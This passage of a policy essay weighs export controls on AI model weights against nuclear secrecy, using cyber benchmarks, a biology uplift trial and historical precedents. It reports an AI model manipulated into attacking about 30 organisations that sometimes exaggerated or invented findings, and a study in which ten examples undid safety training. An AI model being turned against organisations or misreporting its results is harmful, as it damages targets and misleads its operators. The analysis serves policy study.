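These averages can hide large differences on particular tasks. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before Moonshot released the full weights. One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table shows the results as Woodward and Rogoyski report them.

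| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

OpenMC and MCNP differed by less than 1 per cent on the spent-fuel canisters. Kimi K3 trails the best closed models by much more than that at the most dangerous tasks. If the developer of one of those closed models had published its weights that month, attackers would have gained capabilities that no free model offered.

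The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could get from those models. But this is the right comparison for a decision about weights, because someone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. The small samples are a more serious problem. There were only ten attempts, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

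A four-month lag also does not show who can produce the substitute. A university group wrote the first version of OpenMC in less than two years. By contrast, Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of building a leading AI model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for such models. Only a few companies can therefore make a close substitute, and the public gets it only if one of them publishes it.

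That decision could change. China also has export controls, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that it might restrict its companies' future models, for instance after someone used a Chinese model against Chinese interests. Copies already downloaded would still work, but they would become less useful to attackers as defenders fixed the flaws that older models can find. OpenMC doesn't become less useful in this way, because the physics of neutrons stays the same.

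American chip restrictions have nonetheless not cut off the supply of free models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company subject to those restrictions, released R1 in January 2025. It claimed that this open-weight model could rival leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, takes this as proof that export controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models from appearing. The example supports that conclusion, but it leaves open whether R1 would have appeared sooner, or been better, with unrestricted chips.

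### What an attacker still needs

Design codes alone could not have given Iraq or Libya a bomb, because neither had produced enough fissile material for one. In AI, the nearest equivalent to fissile material is the hardware needed to run a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. At half a byte each, they fill 1,400 gigabytes, which takes about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few individuals own that much hardware, but many companies rent it out, and smaller models run on ordinary computers.

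An attack on computers requires little that is scarce apart from the AI model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in March 2026 that one full attempt by a model to carry out a simulated attack on a company cost about £65. No public model finished the attack, but the best completed more than half of it, whereas the best public models 18 months earlier had made almost no progress.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, that had manipulated one of Anthropic's models into attacking about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that campaigns of this kind have so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated software. The attackers were therefore limited partly by their targets' security. Defenders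 can improve that security, but it varies between organisations and cannot be locked away and inspected as plutonium can.

The group also used a closed model through Anthropic's service, so a control on weights would not have affected the campaign. But Anthropic was able to detect it because the company ran the model. Nobody could have detected it that way if the group had run downloaded weights on its own machines.

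The delay formula shows how much this difference matters. Let M now stand for the time an attacker needs for everything except the model, and L for the time until an equally good open-weight model appears. If the attacker can do the other work while waiting, then

delay = max(M, L) − M.

| Other preparation, M | Wait for a free substitute, L | Delay from withholding the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6 months | 6 months |
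| 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 0 months |

Most nuclear programmes resemble the last row, while many cyber attacks resemble the first. The conclusion that secrecy rarely determines when a programme succeeds therefore does not carry over to cyber attacks, where a better model may be all the attacker lacks. It carries over better to biological weapons, whose makers also need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, but only if the model does not help them meet those needs.

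### Can a model teach its user?

Users of a design code have to judge its results themselves, a skill that takes years to learn. An AI model can explain a method and suggest what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph. It may therefore supply some of the tacit knowledge that a code lacks.

The best test of this so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, so the trial measured the marginal effect of the models over what was already available.

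Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with a model and 55 per cent without. None of the differences was statistically significant. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.6.

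This result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help, because the range includes both a small handicap and a more than twofold gain. The trial had only nine successes, and similarly small numbers limited the statistical studies of weapons programmes. It also tested only novices, and someone with a biology degree might know better what to ask. Most importantly, the models are out of date. On cyber tasks, the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many attack steps as the best model 18 months earlier, and help with laboratory work may have improved too.

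Even a clear result from the trial would not by itself settle a decision about weights, because the trial measured what AI help adds to internet access. Anyone can already get much of that help from a commercial chatbot, so releasing weights adds only what the chatbot's safeguards withhold, plus whatever users can gain by retraining the model. Those safeguards may withhold less than their developers hope. Gomes cites a 2024 study in which ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to undo a model's safety training, and the method worked on a closed model through its developer's own retraining service.

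If a model speeds up the other work by guiding its user, the formula above no longer applies. Suppose a laboratory project takes 24 months unaided and 12 with a good model. A group that gets the weights at once finishes in month 12. A group that has to wait six months for a free substitute does a quarter of the work unaided, then the remaining three quarters in nine months, and finishes in month 15. Withholding the weights has delayed it by three months, even though M was far longer than L. Secrecy can therefore delay even a slow project, which it usually could not do for bombs.

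Skill still matters in the attacks seen so far. The model in the 2025 campaign sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, so the human operators had to check its work, much as weapons designers had to know when a code was wrong. But the operators could check whether a password worked in minutes, while a weapons designer might have to wait for a nuclear test.

### What a few months are worth

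Opponents of control can reply that even if closed models are better and attackers would use them, the advantage is short-lived. If a free model catches up within four to seven months, a control on weights delays attackers by only that long. A delay that short could not be detected in nuclear history, because researchers disagree by years about when programmes began and ended.

The reply is right about the length of the delay, but the delay's value depends on what people do in the meantime. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If defenders get such a model six months before attackers do, they can look for the same flaws and repair them, and those repairs will still hold when the free models arrive. The partial clearance of 26 June followed this reasoning, because it gave Mythos 5 first to organisations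 that defend critical infrastructure. The head start only helps if those organisations repair flaws quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI already finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them, in which case much of the head start would be wasted.

A delay of a few months helps less where defences take years to build, as with new vaccines or better-equipped hospitals. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can keep up at all in biology, where they think making weapons is much easier than defending against them. They expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious groups. If they are right, a delay of months only postpones the harm, and a government would have to prevent later open releases as well. The United States cannot do that alone while Chinese companies publish their weights.

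The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily a government can correct them. A government can lift a restriction, as the Commerce Department did after 18 days, but nobody can recall published weights. When the evidence is as thin as it is on biology, this difference is a reason to wait before publishing weights. It is a weaker reason to restrict a service like Fable 5, which its developer can switch off at any time.

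Restrictions also have side effects, some of which shorten the delay they are meant to create. CEPA argues that the June directive led European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese companies with open-weight models. Those models were already attracting customers because they were cheap, so it is hard to tell how much the directive added. But there are precedents. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the possibility of an American cut-off led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own alternatives to GPS. France had likewise started a national computing programme in 1966, during the American computer embargo. If customers and governments respond to AI controls by paying for more open-weight development, L will fall.

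### Nuclear secrecy as a precedent

Several authors cite the secrecy around nuclear weapons as a model for AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that leaks of weapons research and design details pose serious risks, and they want governments to help protect model weights similarly. But they want only enough security to stop terrorists and employees who might publish the weights out of conviction, which is a narrower aim than the nuclear comparison suggests. They consider it implausible to keep weights from a superpower's spies, and think trying to do so would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.

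The history of nuclear codes can neither confirm nor refute that proposal. Every programme in it belonged to a state, and no terrorist group is known to have had fissile material, so there is no evidence of how design secrecy would affect a group that did. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, with licences, inventories and inspections. The nuclear record supports that part of their plan better, since obtaining fissile material delayed more programmes than weapon design did. The parallel is closer for training a new model, which needs enormous numbers of chips, than for running a stolen one.

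Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, go further and offer the Atomic Energy Act, with its "born secret" rule, as a precedent for classifying AI research. They suggest that the rule may have succeeded indirectly, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and no public report shows a terrorist group with one. But a shortage of fissile material would explain both facts even if secrecy had no effect.

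In 1940 physicists led by Leo Szilard agreed to withhold several papers, including one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. This is one of the few cases where keeping a particular result secret may have significantly delayed a rival. But Germany never committed industry to the bomb on the American scale, so the graphite error may not have changed the outcome. Any delay was in M in the delay formula, because the secret concerned plutonium production. The case is therefore a better precedent for guarding research on how to train models than for guarding a finished program.

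Mark and Scher concede that the main difference from nuclear weapons is that the barriers to developing AI are much lower and the necessary materials may be widely available. Without a scarce material like uranium to slow the spread, secrecy matters more, but it is also much harder to enforce when anyone with a computer can work on the problem. They add a legal reason to prefer controls on weights to controls on research. American courts would probably treat a ban on publishing research as censorship, and the constitutional protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights.

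Critics of export controls on AI prefer the precedent of encryption. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The method spread through academic papers and free software, industry objected, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson that export controls struggle against software that people can copy at almost no cost. Graylin and Rosenwasser likewise argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI by export controls and would do better to regulate AI at home. But encryption resembles a transport code, because a few capable people could write their own version from a published method. Nobody can write a frontier model that way, so the precedent shows how hard it is to stop weights from spreading once they are out, but is much weaker evidence about how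 long a developer can keep them secret.

Gomes makes the strongest claim against restriction, which is that it can reduce safety. He argues that people who cannot get a capable model legally will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, where nobody can see what they are doing. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and to a survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders said their organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get round rules, but not that restricting weights made anyone less safe, because the smugglers dealt in chips and the staff mostly wanted convenience.

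Gomes's argument is more persuasive about honest users in poorer countries. Only 39 countries host a public cloud region, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI models need. For many other countries, downloading a model is the most realistic way to run AI under their own control. Gomes accepts that having the weights also lets users remove the safeguards, and he calls the benefit and the danger inseparable. He would build the checks into hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running, and have an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency oversee the system. Governments would first have to deal with the millions of chips already in use that lack this feature.

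In the meantime, he sees some value in monitored cloud access, which keeps more of the activity where someone can audit it. Some foreign researchers already run MCNP on a server that works this way. Anthropic's service did too, and the company caught the 2025 attackers by watching how they used its model. Because of the June directive, everyone lost monitored access to Anthropic's two most capable models, while people abroad could still download open-weight models that nobody monitors.
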